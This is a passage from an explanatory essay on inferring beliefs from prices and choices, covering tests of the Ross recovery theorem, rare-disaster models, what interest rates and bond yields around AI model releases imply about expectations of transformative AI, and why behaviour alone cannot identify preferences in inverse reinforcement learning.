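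This version can handle permanent changes in consumption, but only because the formula adds information that prices lack. The observer must know how much people will consume in each state and be right about the shape of their utility function. The formula would not fit investors with recursive preferences, for example.

### What happens with real option prices

Ross tried his method on S&P 500 options from a single day, 27 April 2011. He divided the index into 11 levels, from 36% below its current value to 57% above it, and estimated the matrix of quarterly state prices that best fitted options lasting up to three years. The table shows the chance of a fall of more than 32% over six months.

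| Source of the probability | Chance of the fall |
|---|---|
| Option prices, risk-neutral | about 2.3% |
| Ross's method | 1.2% |
| Monthly returns from 1960 to 2010 | 0.08% |

If the middle figure is right, investors thought such a crash was 15 times as likely as the record suggests, and their dislike of losses accounts for about half of the risk-neutral probability. Ross hoped that figures like this would help explain the rare disasters that investors may fear but economists seldom observe.

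The comparison with history somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Ross built the six-month returns by drawing months at random from the record. This breaks up runs of turbulent months, when large falls often happen. The example of lasting damage suggests another explanation for the difference. If crashes permanently reduce what people can consume, the method will overstate the probability of a crash even when investors agree with the historical record.

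The estimates were also fragile. The state prices implied an interest rate of 7.9% a year over three years, well above market rates at the time, which is a serious error for a method that infers risk aversion from interest rates. The recovered quarterly discount factor was 1.0018, as if people preferred to wait for their money, although monthly data gave 0.9977. Ross presented the exercise as an illustration and attributed the inaccurate interest rates to his rough calculation of state prices.

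*An Empirical Analysis of the Ross Recovery Theorem*, an early follow-up by Audrino, Huitema and Ludwig, found that changes in the mean, spread and other features of the recovered distribution could help an investor decide when to hold the S&P 500. But this doesn't show that the recovered probabilities are accurate, because a forecast that is always double the true value can still rise and fall at the right times.

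Jensen and colleagues tested their generalised method on S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2015. They estimated state prices in two ways and used two formulas for the kernel, which gave four estimates of the market's expected return each month. None reliably predicted the next month's return, and for three of them the estimated relationship had the wrong sign.

Failure to predict monthly returns is weak evidence by itself, since returns vary so much that even correct expectations might fail to predict them over 20 years of data. The disagreement among the four versions is more troubling, because chance variation in returns cannot explain it. All four were meant to measure the same expectation from the same options, yet their average correlation was only 0.35.

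The recovered volatility did much better, explaining between 51% and 55% of the variation in volatility over the following month. The four versions had an average correlation of 0.98. The VIX, a standard index of the volatility implied by options, explained 55%, although it was more biased. This success is only weak evidence that the method can separate beliefs from the value of money, because risk-neutral volatility is already a good guide to actual volatility. The expected return is harder to recover, because risk-neutral probabilities replace it with the riskless rate. A test of the whole distribution rejected the recovered probabilities, though Jensen and colleagues note that their choices of states and options could be at fault instead of the theory.

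Jackwerth and Menner (2020) tested Ross's original theorem most thoroughly in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem Work Empirically?*, using more than 30 years of S&P 500 options. The recovered distributions were incompatible with the returns that followed and failed to predict either returns or their variance. Adding economically reasonable constraints made the results worse. In their 2017 draft, they partly attributed the poor results to numerical instability, meaning that small changes in option prices can considerably change the recovered distributions.

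They also tried two much simpler methods, and the data rejected neither. One converted risk-neutral probabilities into real-world ones by assuming an investor with constant relative risk aversion. The other used the distribution of past returns. These results don't prove the simple methods right, but they leave much less reason to use Ross's more complicated one. Specifying a level of risk aversion requires a stronger assumption about tastes than Ross makes, but it seems to give better probabilities.

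Mu (2022), in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates*, showed that the recovered and risk-neutral distributions are identical when interest rates are the same for every maturity, and found them close in a market example where rates varied by maturity. Mu (2025), in *Ross Recovery Theorem, Risk-Free Rates, and Risk-Neutral Returns*, concluded from S&P 500 options that Ross's theorem does not match the market and adds little to risk-neutral probabilities.

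This is expected from how the method works. In the two-state economy, a slump temporarily doubles marginal utility, which makes interest rates swing from −4% to 40%. Actual interest rates move far less, so the method implies that marginal utility does too, and it leaves most of the gap between risk-neutral and real-world probabilities in place.

### What one person would buy at other prices

In *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand* (2017), Felix Kübler and Herakles Polemarchakis instead asked what an observer could learn by watching one person's purchases as asset prices and her wealth change. Her demand contains much more information than market prices do, because it shows how much she would buy at many different prices, while market prices show only the prices at which trading stopped.

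Anna, Ben and Clara, the three investors from the first slump example, illustrate the difference. When the slump claim costs 0.30, all three choose to be half as rich in a slump as in normal times, although they put the probability of a slump at 1/10, 2/11 and 4/13 respectively. Suppose an experimenter offers them slump claims at lower prices and raises the price of the normal claim by the same amount each time, so that a riskless bond still costs 0.975. The table shows how rich each would choose to be in a slump, as a multiple of their wealth in normal times.

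| Price of the slump claim | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any amount |
| 0.177 | 0.71 | 1 | Everything in slump claims |
| 0.0975 | 1 | 2 | Everything in slump claims |

The experimenter can recover a person's belief from the price at which that person chooses equal wealth in both states. Marginal utility is then the same in both states, so it cancels, and the ratio of the two state prices equals the odds the person believes. Ben chooses equal wealth at a price of 0.177, and dividing by 0.975 gives his belief of 2/11. Anna does so at 0.0975, which gives 1/10. Clara never chooses equal wealth, but the price at which she switches from one claim to the other reveals her belief just as well.

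This shortcut requires the experimenter to know each person's total wealth in each state. Kübler and Polemarchakis show that she can often do without it. Suppose she sees only x_s, the number of claims a person holds on each state, and not the other wealth e_s that the person will have there. Taking logarithms of the condition for an optimal choice gives

log(π₁/π₂) = log(p₁·u'(e₁ + x₁)) − log(p₂·u'(e₂ + x₂))

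As prices and the person's budget vary, her choices trace out the two terms on the right as separate curves, one for each state. Both curves come from the same marginal utility function, so they have the same shape, but one is shifted horizontally by the difference in other wealth and vertically by the logarithm of the believed odds. If the curves bend, the experimenter can usually distinguish the two shifts and so find the odds.

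Exponential utility is an exception. The logarithm of its marginal utility is a straight line, so shifting it sideways, as a change in other income does, has the same effect as shifting it up or down, as a change in believed probability does. If someone with this utility buys many claims that pay out in a slump, we could never tell from her purchases whether she thinks a slump is likely or expects to lose other income in one.

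Kübler and Polemarchakis's result also holds when markets are incomplete, so that people cannot trade a claim on every state, and when the observer sees demand only over a limited range of prices. The observer does not need to know the person's attitude to risk. But the person must maximise expected utility with the same utility function in every state. Otherwise, the observer could not recover the person's beliefs even from demand at every possible price, for the same reason that no set of bets reveals Mr Smith's view of his wife's operation.

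Market prices can't replace this kind of data because they don't show what anyone would have bought at a different price. If the slump claim costs 0.30 today, nobody sees how many Ben would have wanted at 0.177. The price may fall to 0.177 next month, but probably because good news has made a slump less likely, and that news will have changed Ben's belief too. Investors as a group must also hold whatever assets exist, and prices adjust until they are willing to. Total holdings may therefore stay the same while prices change, so the market as a whole never traces out a demand curve.

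Records of individual portfolios come closer. Ross cites Philip Dybvig and Chris Rogers, who showed that a single history of one investor's portfolio choices can reveal her utility function if share prices follow a particular kind of random path. But such records seldom include everything the investor owns, and her beliefs may change as she trades. An experimenter could avoid the problem of changing beliefs by asking a person in one sitting what she would buy at each of many prices, then carrying out the trade at one of those prices, picked at random.

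## Events that change what money is worth

The larger and rarer an event is, the harder it is to separate beliefs about its probability from what money would be worth if it happened. A larger event changes the marginal utility of money more, so an error about risk aversion distorts the inferred belief more. If the event is also rare, there are few past cases to help correct that error.

Suppose the risk-neutral probability of some event next year is 12%. If the event would cut everyone's consumption by only 2%, the believed probability is between 11% and 12% whether relative risk aversion γ is 2 or 4. If it would cut consumption by 40%, the believed probability depends heavily on γ.

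| | γ = 4 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of the disaster in a year | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Believed odds | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Marginal utility in the disaster, 1/0.6^γ | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Risk-neutral odds | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 12% | 12% |
| Chance of 50 years without a disaster | 42% | 9% |

Fifty years without a disaster favour the first belief by about 4.5 to 1. An economist who initially thought the two beliefs equally likely would still give the second an 18% chance of being correct. If one disaster had happened in those 50 years, the evidence would favour the first by only 1.6 to 1. She has to assume that the probability of a disaster stayed the same throughout the period.

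Share returns don't help tell the two investors apart unless the record includes a disaster. Suppose shares would do 40 percentage points worse than riskless bonds in a disaster. Shares and bonds must have the same average return under the risk-neutral probabilities, so in both columns of the table, shares have to beat bonds in ordinary years by 40 × 0.12/0.88, or a little over 5 points. If we include disasters, the first investor expects shares to beat bonds by 4.6 points a year on average, and the second expects 3.3.

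### Disasters and the return on shares

Shares in the seven largest rich economies returned about 7 points a year more than government bills over the twentieth century. Mehra and Prescott argued in 1985 that ordinary risk aversion could not explain a premium this large. Barro (2006) shows in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* that the standard model gives a premium of 0.16 points with risk aversion of γ = 4 and consumption as steady as it was in these countries after 1954. To get 7 points, γ would have to be 175.

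Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors demand the premium because they fear a rare collapse like the Great Depression. Barro thinks most economists dismissed the idea because it seemed to need disasters more frequent and more severe than those on record. He counted the disasters in 35 countries over 100 years and found 60 cases in which output per person fell by at least 15%, which implies a 1.7% chance per country each year. The average fall was 29% and the largest was 64%.

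With disasters of these sizes and γ = 4, his model gives a premium of 3.6 points, or 5.4 after allowing for companies' debts, which make shares riskier. The interest rate on bills also drops from an unrealistic 12.7% to 3.5%, because people who fear a disaster save more. With γ = 3, the premium after allowing for debts is only 2.4 points.

Many combinations of probability, severity and risk aversion produce the same premium. These all give 7 points.

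| Size of disasters | γ needed if the probability is 1.7% a year | Probability needed if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the historical record | 4.3 | 2.2% |
| Always a 50% fall | 3.3 | 1.0% |
| Always a 25% fall | 10.0 | 13.9% |

The 60 cases in the historical record narrow these choices less than 60 independent cases would, because 47 of them, by Barro's classification, belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. The United States had only one, the 31% fall from 1929 to 1933. Barro reasonably leaves out a 28% fall after 1944, because consumer spending held up while the government demobilised. Using the 1.7% figure for American investors means assuming that they judged their own risks partly by what had happened to Austria and Japan.

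Critics object that such a model can fit almost anything, since anyone who needs a higher premium can assume that investors fear something slightly worse. *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2024) proposes a way to measure how serious this problem is for a given model, based on how much more precise estimates of the economy's behaviour become when an economist also imposes the model's equations linking the economy to asset prices. If the gain is large, most of the apparent knowledge about the economy comes from the model rather than from data on the economy.

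In the earlier example, fifty years without a disaster are compatible with any yearly probability from zero to about 6%. If we also use the 12% risk-neutral probability and assume γ = 4, the estimate narrows to 1.7%. The record of disasters doesn't support that precision, which depends entirely on the assumed γ.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model with a large measure is hard to reject with statistical tests and tends to fit new data poorly. One of their two examples is a disaster model in which the probability of disaster changes over time. Such models are especially hard to check because nobody observes the probability in any particular month. A large measure is a good reason not to treat the disaster probability in a successful model as a measurement of what investors believe. It doesn't make the model false, since investors may well fear things that economists cannot count.

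### Contracts and bets on human extinction

A contract that pays 1 if humanity dies out this year is the extreme case. Nobody would be left to spend the money, so marginal utility and the state price are both zero, whatever the probability of extinction. A trader who thinks extinction has a 30% chance will pay no more for the contract than one who thinks it impossible.

The price of the opposite contract, which pays 1 if humanity survives, doesn't reveal the chance of extinction either. A riskless bond is also useless to its owner after extinction, so the bond and the contract should cost the same. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows more generally that the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date does not depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then. An observer has to compare the value of money now with the value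 of money later to learn anything about that chance.

One way to bet on extinction is therefore to give the person who fears it the money up front. Suppose Omar gives Vera 100 today, and she promises to repay 200 in ten years if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, she will have had 100 to spend and will owe nothing.

Suppose also that 200 is the most she would agree to repay, an interest rate of 6.9% a year, continuously compounded. If she discounts the future by 1% a year out of impatience and expects to be no richer in ten years, the other 5.9 points must come from her fear of extinction, which implies that she sees a 45% chance of it within the decade. But suppose she discounts by 2% a year, has γ = 2, and expects her consumption to grow by 2% a year. Impatience and growth then account for 6 points, and the remaining 0.9 implies a chance of only 9%. The bet replaces a payoff that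 nobody can use with one that both sides value, but Vera's terms still depend on her patience and expected wealth as well as her belief.

The bet is also a loan, so Vera will compare it with other loans. If a bank will lend to her at 3%, she can have 100 today and owe 134 in ten years, and she won't have to repay the bank after an extinction either. She has no reason to accept Omar's terms, however frightened she is. Omar's other savings would also be useless after an extinction, so he prefers 200 to 134 at any probability of survival above zero, and his willingness to bet doesn't show that he expects to survive.

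If Vera and Omar can both borrow and save freely at 3%, they would both agree to a small bet only at 3%. Anna, Ben and Clara were in the same situation when an experimenter offered them tiny bets on a slump after they had finished trading. The bet is more informative if Vera cannot borrow elsewhere, but then she may want the 100 because she is short of cash. Omar also has to trust her to set aside money for a future she may not expect to see.

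### What an interest rate mixes together

Governments, companies and households borrow and lend across decades all the time, so researchers have looked for the same beliefs in interest rates. Let g be the expected growth rate of consumption, ρ the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and h the yearly chance of extinction. A bond that pays 1 next year is worth the time discount, multiplied by the chance of survival and by the ratio of next year's marginal utility to today's. With constant relative risk aversion and no other uncertainty, this gives approximately

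r = ρ + h + γ × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation. People who expect to be richer later would like to spend some of that wealth now, and people who may not be alive later have less reason to save. Borrowers have to offer both groups a higher rate.

| | Steady growth | Fear of extinction | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, ρ | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Extinction hazard, h | 0% | 3% | 0% |
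| Relative risk aversion, γ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected growth, g | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Real interest rate, r | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Investors in the first two columns have the same preferences and lend at the same rate, but those in the second think humanity has a 26% chance of dying out within ten years. Investors in the third column are as confident about survival as those in the first and expect growth to be twice as fast, but they value extra money in good times more than the first group does.

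Some of this ambiguity does not matter when asking whether markets expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough either to speed up growth dramatically or to threaten human survival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) asked this question in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Both prospects should raise interest rates, so a low rate is evidence against both. In the essay that preceded the paper, they pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

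Low interest rates are better evidence against investors confidently expecting money to become worthless than against their seeing a moderate chance of it. Suppose investors think there is a probability P that money will be worthless in 30 years, either because humanity is extinct or because goods are so abundant that nobody needs money. The price of a bond that pays in 30 years is then 1 − P times what it would otherwise be. If P is 10%, this adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, and if P is 30%, it adds 1.2. An economist who misjudges people's impatience by one percentage point could therefore overlook a one-in-four chance.

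The formula also omits uncertainty about the future, which lowers rates by making people save more. The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors poor has the opposite effect from the risk of extinction, as in Barro's model, where fear of disaster lowered the bill rate. With γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance of losing 40% of consumption lowers the interest rate by about 1.8 percentage points if bonds still pay. That would offset the effect of an extinction hazard of 1.8% a year. An extinction hazard raises rates only if people who fear it save less, and some may plan only for the futures in which they survive.

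Faster growth might not raise rates much either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI brings new products as well as more of the old ones, money could remain valuable to people who are much richer, because they would have new things to buy. But Andrews and Farboodi report that a later version of Chow and colleagues' paper finds higher medium-term real rates in countries with higher actual and expected growth. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

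Interest rates may depend more on who receives the gains from growth than on how much growth there is. Two models by Caleb Maresca give opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect the benefits of AI to go to those who are already wealthy, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to 10–16%. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to nearly zero. If AI makes shareholders rich and replaces most human labour, people who live on wages may expect to be poorer and look for safe savings. An observer who applied the simple formula to this economy would conclude that investors expected stagnation.

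### Bond yields when companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. People's impatience presumably doesn't change when a company releases an AI model, so comparing yields shortly before and after the release should remove its effect. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

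Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured the changes in yields around them. Corrected for the many bonds they tested, the p-value was 0.04 for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.13 for 30 days. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards and backwards relative to the release dates, gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.15.

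The pattern was clearer when they sorted the releases by whether each seemed to be good news about AI progress. For 17 of the 30 releases, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved towards an earlier arrival of general AI around the release date. Yields fell significantly around those releases, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 in the random-date test, but not around the other 13. The direction of the result stayed the same when they left out any one, two or three releases, though leaving out some pairs and trios made the result statistically insignificant.

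The fall in yields may not have been a response to AI news. It began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which could mean that information leaked or that something else was moving the market. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use, showed a clear response, and it would be odd if news about AI affected government bonds but not Nvidia.

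Under the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised rates, so the effect is surprising if it is real. Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula that includes uncertainty about long-run growth. An error in the growth rate compounds over time, so greater uncertainty should lower rates more at distant horizons. But they found that rates beyond ten years fell roughly evenly, by 0.098 points per release, which left growth and extreme outcomes as the explanations.

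With γ = 2, investors lowered either their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points per release, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points. The growth figure would be half as large with γ = 4. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the second explanation implies that bond investors in late 2022 put the chance of extinction or abundance at 3% or more a year from the 2030s onwards. Andrews and Farboodi consider both numbers surprisingly large.

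They also checked whether a lower chance of extinction or abundance could be the whole explanation. Such a change would not affect the ratio between the prices of an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay on the same date. That ratio did change at long maturities, so something else must have changed too. Lower expected inflation would be enough to change the ratio, so a change in the chance of extinction could still account for all of the fall in inflation-protected yields.

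Yields could also have fallen without investors becoming gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction. Maresca's low-rate model offers one explanation. AI may also enrich people who save most of what they gain, or improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which is evidence against the safer-debt explanation. Fear of a disaster short of extinction would lower yields too. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but that they cannot distinguish between the explanations with their data.

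Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit the idea that rates depend on who gains from AI, since more people can profit from a model that is free to use. But the number of releases is small, and dividing them into groups makes chance patterns more likely.

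Investment spending offers evidence that doesn't depend on bond yields. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025 and a forecast that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Their model implies expectations of high but very uncertain economic growth. The spending reflects the expectations of the companies' managers, who may be more optimistic than government bond buyers. The managers might also expect to earn the money by taking business from other firms, which would not require faster economic growth.

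## Why choices do not reveal values without assumptions about rationality

Most methods for separating beliefs from the value of money assume that people choose what serves their aims, given what they believe. Without that assumption, it is much harder to tell what people want.

Suppose Nora regularly buys a herbal remedy that does nothing for her headaches. She may want relief and believe the remedy works. She may know it doesn't work but enjoy the ritual of preparing it. Or she may want relief, know the remedy is useless, and still buy it out of habit, against her own aims. The purchase fits all three explanations, but in the first case a friend should tell her about the clinical trials, in the second he should leave her alone, and in the third he might help her break the habit.

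### What the price of a good measures

A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the largest sum she would give up to get it. It depends on how much she has. With logarithmic utility and wealth w, she will pay a sum m for a benefit of 0.01 units of utility as long as

ln(w) − ln(w − m) ≤ 0.01

so m is at most about 0.01 × w. The benefit is worth about 100 to someone with 10,000 and about 1,000 to someone with 100,000. (This comparison assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for both people, which their choices can't confirm.)

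Willingness to pay also depends on belief. If Nora thinks the remedy has a probability p of working, and relief would add h to her utility, she will pay up to about w × p × h, where w is her wealth. If her wealth is 10,000 and she will pay at most 20, then p × h is about 0.002. She might be sure of a tiny benefit, with p = 1 and h = 0.002, or doubtful about a much larger one, with p = 0.02 and h = 0.1.

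A market price combines many people's tastes, beliefs and budgets. Suppose utility is logarithmic in the good as well as in everything else. Each person then spends a fixed share a of her wealth on the good, and a larger share means a stronger taste. If X units are for sale, total spending must equal the price times X, so

price = (sum of a × w)/X

Wealthier people's tastes have more influence on the prices of goods, much as their beliefs have more influence on prices in a prediction market. Suppose ten people with 10,000 each spend 1% of their wealth on a medicine, and one person with 100,000 spends 1% of hers on a perfume. If there are ten bottles of each, both sell for 100 a bottle.

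The price also measures only what one *more* bottle is worth to the buyers. Someone who pays 100 for an extra bottle of the medicine might give up nearly everything she owns rather than have none. If the buyers learned that the medicine didn't work, its price would collapse even though they still cared about their health as much as before.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn about someone's values without knowing how rational that person is. The paper concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of AI in which a program infers a *reward function*, a score for every action in every situation, from people's actions. Researchers hope that an AI system could learn human values this way. Such programs usually assume that people choose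 the actions with the best consequences, apart from random errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person using three objects. Her *policy*, π, is what she does in every possible situation. Her *reward function*, R, represents what she wants. Her *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

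They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So Nora's behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of what she wants.

That planner is contrived, but reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a more troubling example. Let −R be R with every score reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its reverse. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. If p is perfectly rational, it picks the actions with the highest total reward, and −p picks those with the lowest. A rational person who wants R therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants the opposite.

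Suppose Nora buys the remedy at 20, keeps buying it after reading about a trial in which it failed, and refuses to buy it at 60. Each pair below produces that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational | She enjoys the ritual, and it is worth between 20 and 60 to her |
| Rational, except that she ignores trial results | She wants relief, and expects 20 to 60 worth of it |
| Anti-rational: picks whatever scores lowest | She dislikes the ritual and likes to lose money |
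| Greedy: picks whatever scores highest right now | She scores 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows the same routine whatever she wants | She wants nothing |

Rescaling a consistent bettor's beliefs and utilities could change how much she valued money in each state. Without assumptions about rationality, a person's choices don't even show whether she likes or dislikes an outcome.

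The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on Nora's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the gap between the best achievable total reward and the reward a policy earns. Whatever a helper does, his regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some compatible reward function.

In the worst possible case, a policy has regret D under some reward function R. Under R, the helper's policy scores between this worst policy and the best one. If it is in the lower half of that range, its regret is at least D/2. If it is in the upper half, it scores at least D/2 above the worst policy, so under −R it scores at least D/2 below that policy. Nora's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the helper can't rule out either.

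Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. The likeness is rather loose, because what Nora wants is itself a fact about her. Their theorem concerns the gap between facts about her behaviour and facts about her aims.

### Why more situations and simpler explanations do not help

Further observation would not settle the matter. A friend could offer Nora a different evening ritual, or ask her why she buys the remedy. Her response would rule out some of the pairs in the table, but new pairs would fit it. If she rejected the new ritual, for example, she must like something particular about the remedy if she is rational, or dislike it if she is anti-rational.

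Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has all such evidence from the start because she knows Nora's entire policy, which covers what Nora would do in every situation, including how Nora would answer any question. The theorem still holds. More data would help the observer work out which reward functions fit each planner, but not which planner Nora has.

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

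1. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can get the greedy and indifferent pairs in the table by adding a few lines. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
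3. Anyone who has a program for a pair can get its reverse by adding two minus signs, so a person's true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

The second step works even if Nora's real wants and biases are the shortest way to describe what she does. A program for the indifferent pair can use them to calculate her behaviour and then output that she wants nothing.

Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ slightly in length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. If minimising takes slightly longer to write than maximising, the prior will favour a rational Nora over an anti-rational one. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal theorem fails in some strange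 languages. An observer who picks a language because it makes rationality short to write has already assumed rationality.

To show that simplicity favours the wrong answers, they also need the true pair to be much more complex than the greedy and indifferent ones. They state this as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner must specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so dividing behaviour into aims and errors adds information that the behaviour does not contain. The conjecture seems plausible, but it rests on the fact that no one knows a simple way to make this division.

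Other measures of simplicity face similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of this for measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the greedy and indifferent pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the greedy pair in half of all situations and the indifferent pair in the other half.

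### The smaller ambiguity for rational people

The theorem differs from an older problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Even if an observer knows that a person is perfectly rational, several reward functions can explain what she does. Some differences between these functions are harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 1 to each leaves the same plans best.

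A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), and let β again be the discount factor. Then replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with

r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ(s)

The new reward adds an amount on arrival in a situation and subtracts it in the next step. Over an endless sequence of steps, the total changes only by −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same for every plan, so the best plan remains the best. If Φ is 5 in the pharmacy and 0 everywhere else, Nora's added enjoyment of arriving there equals her added dislike of leaving in present value, so her behaviour doesn't change.

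*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, their behaviour identifies the reward function only up to such a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general situations and actions, and adds that the observer learns nothing about the rewards for behaviour that never occurs.

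Joar Skalse and co-authors have studied how much ambiguity remains in various models of reward learning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a related question about an AI agent's *world model*, which includes its picture of how the world works and what it rewards. It examines which actions the agent might take in new circumstances when an observer can't tell apart the world models that fit its behaviour, rather than listing all of those models.

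Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching a rational person in enough environments where actions have different consequences can resolve this kind of ambiguity, apart from the harmless changes of scale. Suppose the pharmacy starts to send customers home as soon as they arrive. If Nora enjoys arriving and dislikes only the act of leaving, she can now enjoy arriving without having to do the part she dislikes, so she should visit more often. But watching her in more environments would not distinguish a rational Nora from an anti-rational one with reversed rewards, because both would act the same in every environment.

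Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, prove a similar positive result for choices between two options at a time. It applies to someone whose choices follow a consistent ranking that does not jump between nearly identical options. An experimenter who offers enough well-spread pairs can approximate the ranking as closely as she likes, provided she also knows some direction in which more is better, such as more of every good.

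Without this last condition, a ranking that fits any finite number of choices may be badly wrong. Chambers and his co-authors construct a case in which the experimenter ends up concluding that the person is indifferent among all the options. So the observer needs to know something about what people like, even when they choose consistently. And the theorem recovers the ranking that generates Nora's choices, which reflects her values only if she chooses what she values.

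### Inferring mistakes and values together

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that, under modest assumptions, people's choices can reveal both their mistakes and their preferences.

They first point out that choices may not reveal what makes a person better off, even if she is rational. Suppose her happiness depends on what she could have chosen as well as on what she gets. She might be happiest if a painful death were her only option, yet choose cake over death whenever she can. Letting her choose between having options and having none doesn't help, because that choice already gives her options. Everyone would reject this possibility, but on the basis of common sense rather than her behaviour. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a shorter 2007 article by Kőszegi and Rabin, gives more realistic cases. Someone who always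 shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and prefer not to have been asked.

In their method, an observer starts with a bet for which people's preferences are obvious and uses it to find out what they believe. She compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, she looks for a general theory of the mistake and applies it to choices where preferences are less obvious.

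In their example, a woman bets on the next flip of a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails, and takes one that pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. Before seeing any flips, she takes the better bet. If money is worth the same to her after heads as after tails, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

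The observer can now explain why, after three heads, the woman prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She gives up a fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges better. If she puts the chance of tails at 0.6 and values each kind of fruit in proportion to how many she gets, an orange must be worth more than 3.5 apples to her. An observer who assumed she had no mistaken beliefs would have found her choices baffling.

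The same approach could help with Nora. An experimenter could offer her bets on whether patients in a new trial will do better with the remedy than with a placebo. The patients should be strangers, so that their recovery does not affect the value of money to her. If she bets heavily on the remedy, she probably believes in it. If she bets against it and still buys it, the experimenter can drop the first explanation but would still need another way to tell ritual from habit.

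The bets reveal Nora's beliefs only if she prefers more money to less and acts accordingly, so the example does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. An anti-rational Nora, who wanted to lose money but always chose what she wanted least, would place the same bets. Kőszegi and Rabin would call such a theory "wacky". They are right to reject it, but they do so because of what they already know about people. They acknowledge that their method needs assumptions that choices cannot confirm, and argue that standard economics needs them too.

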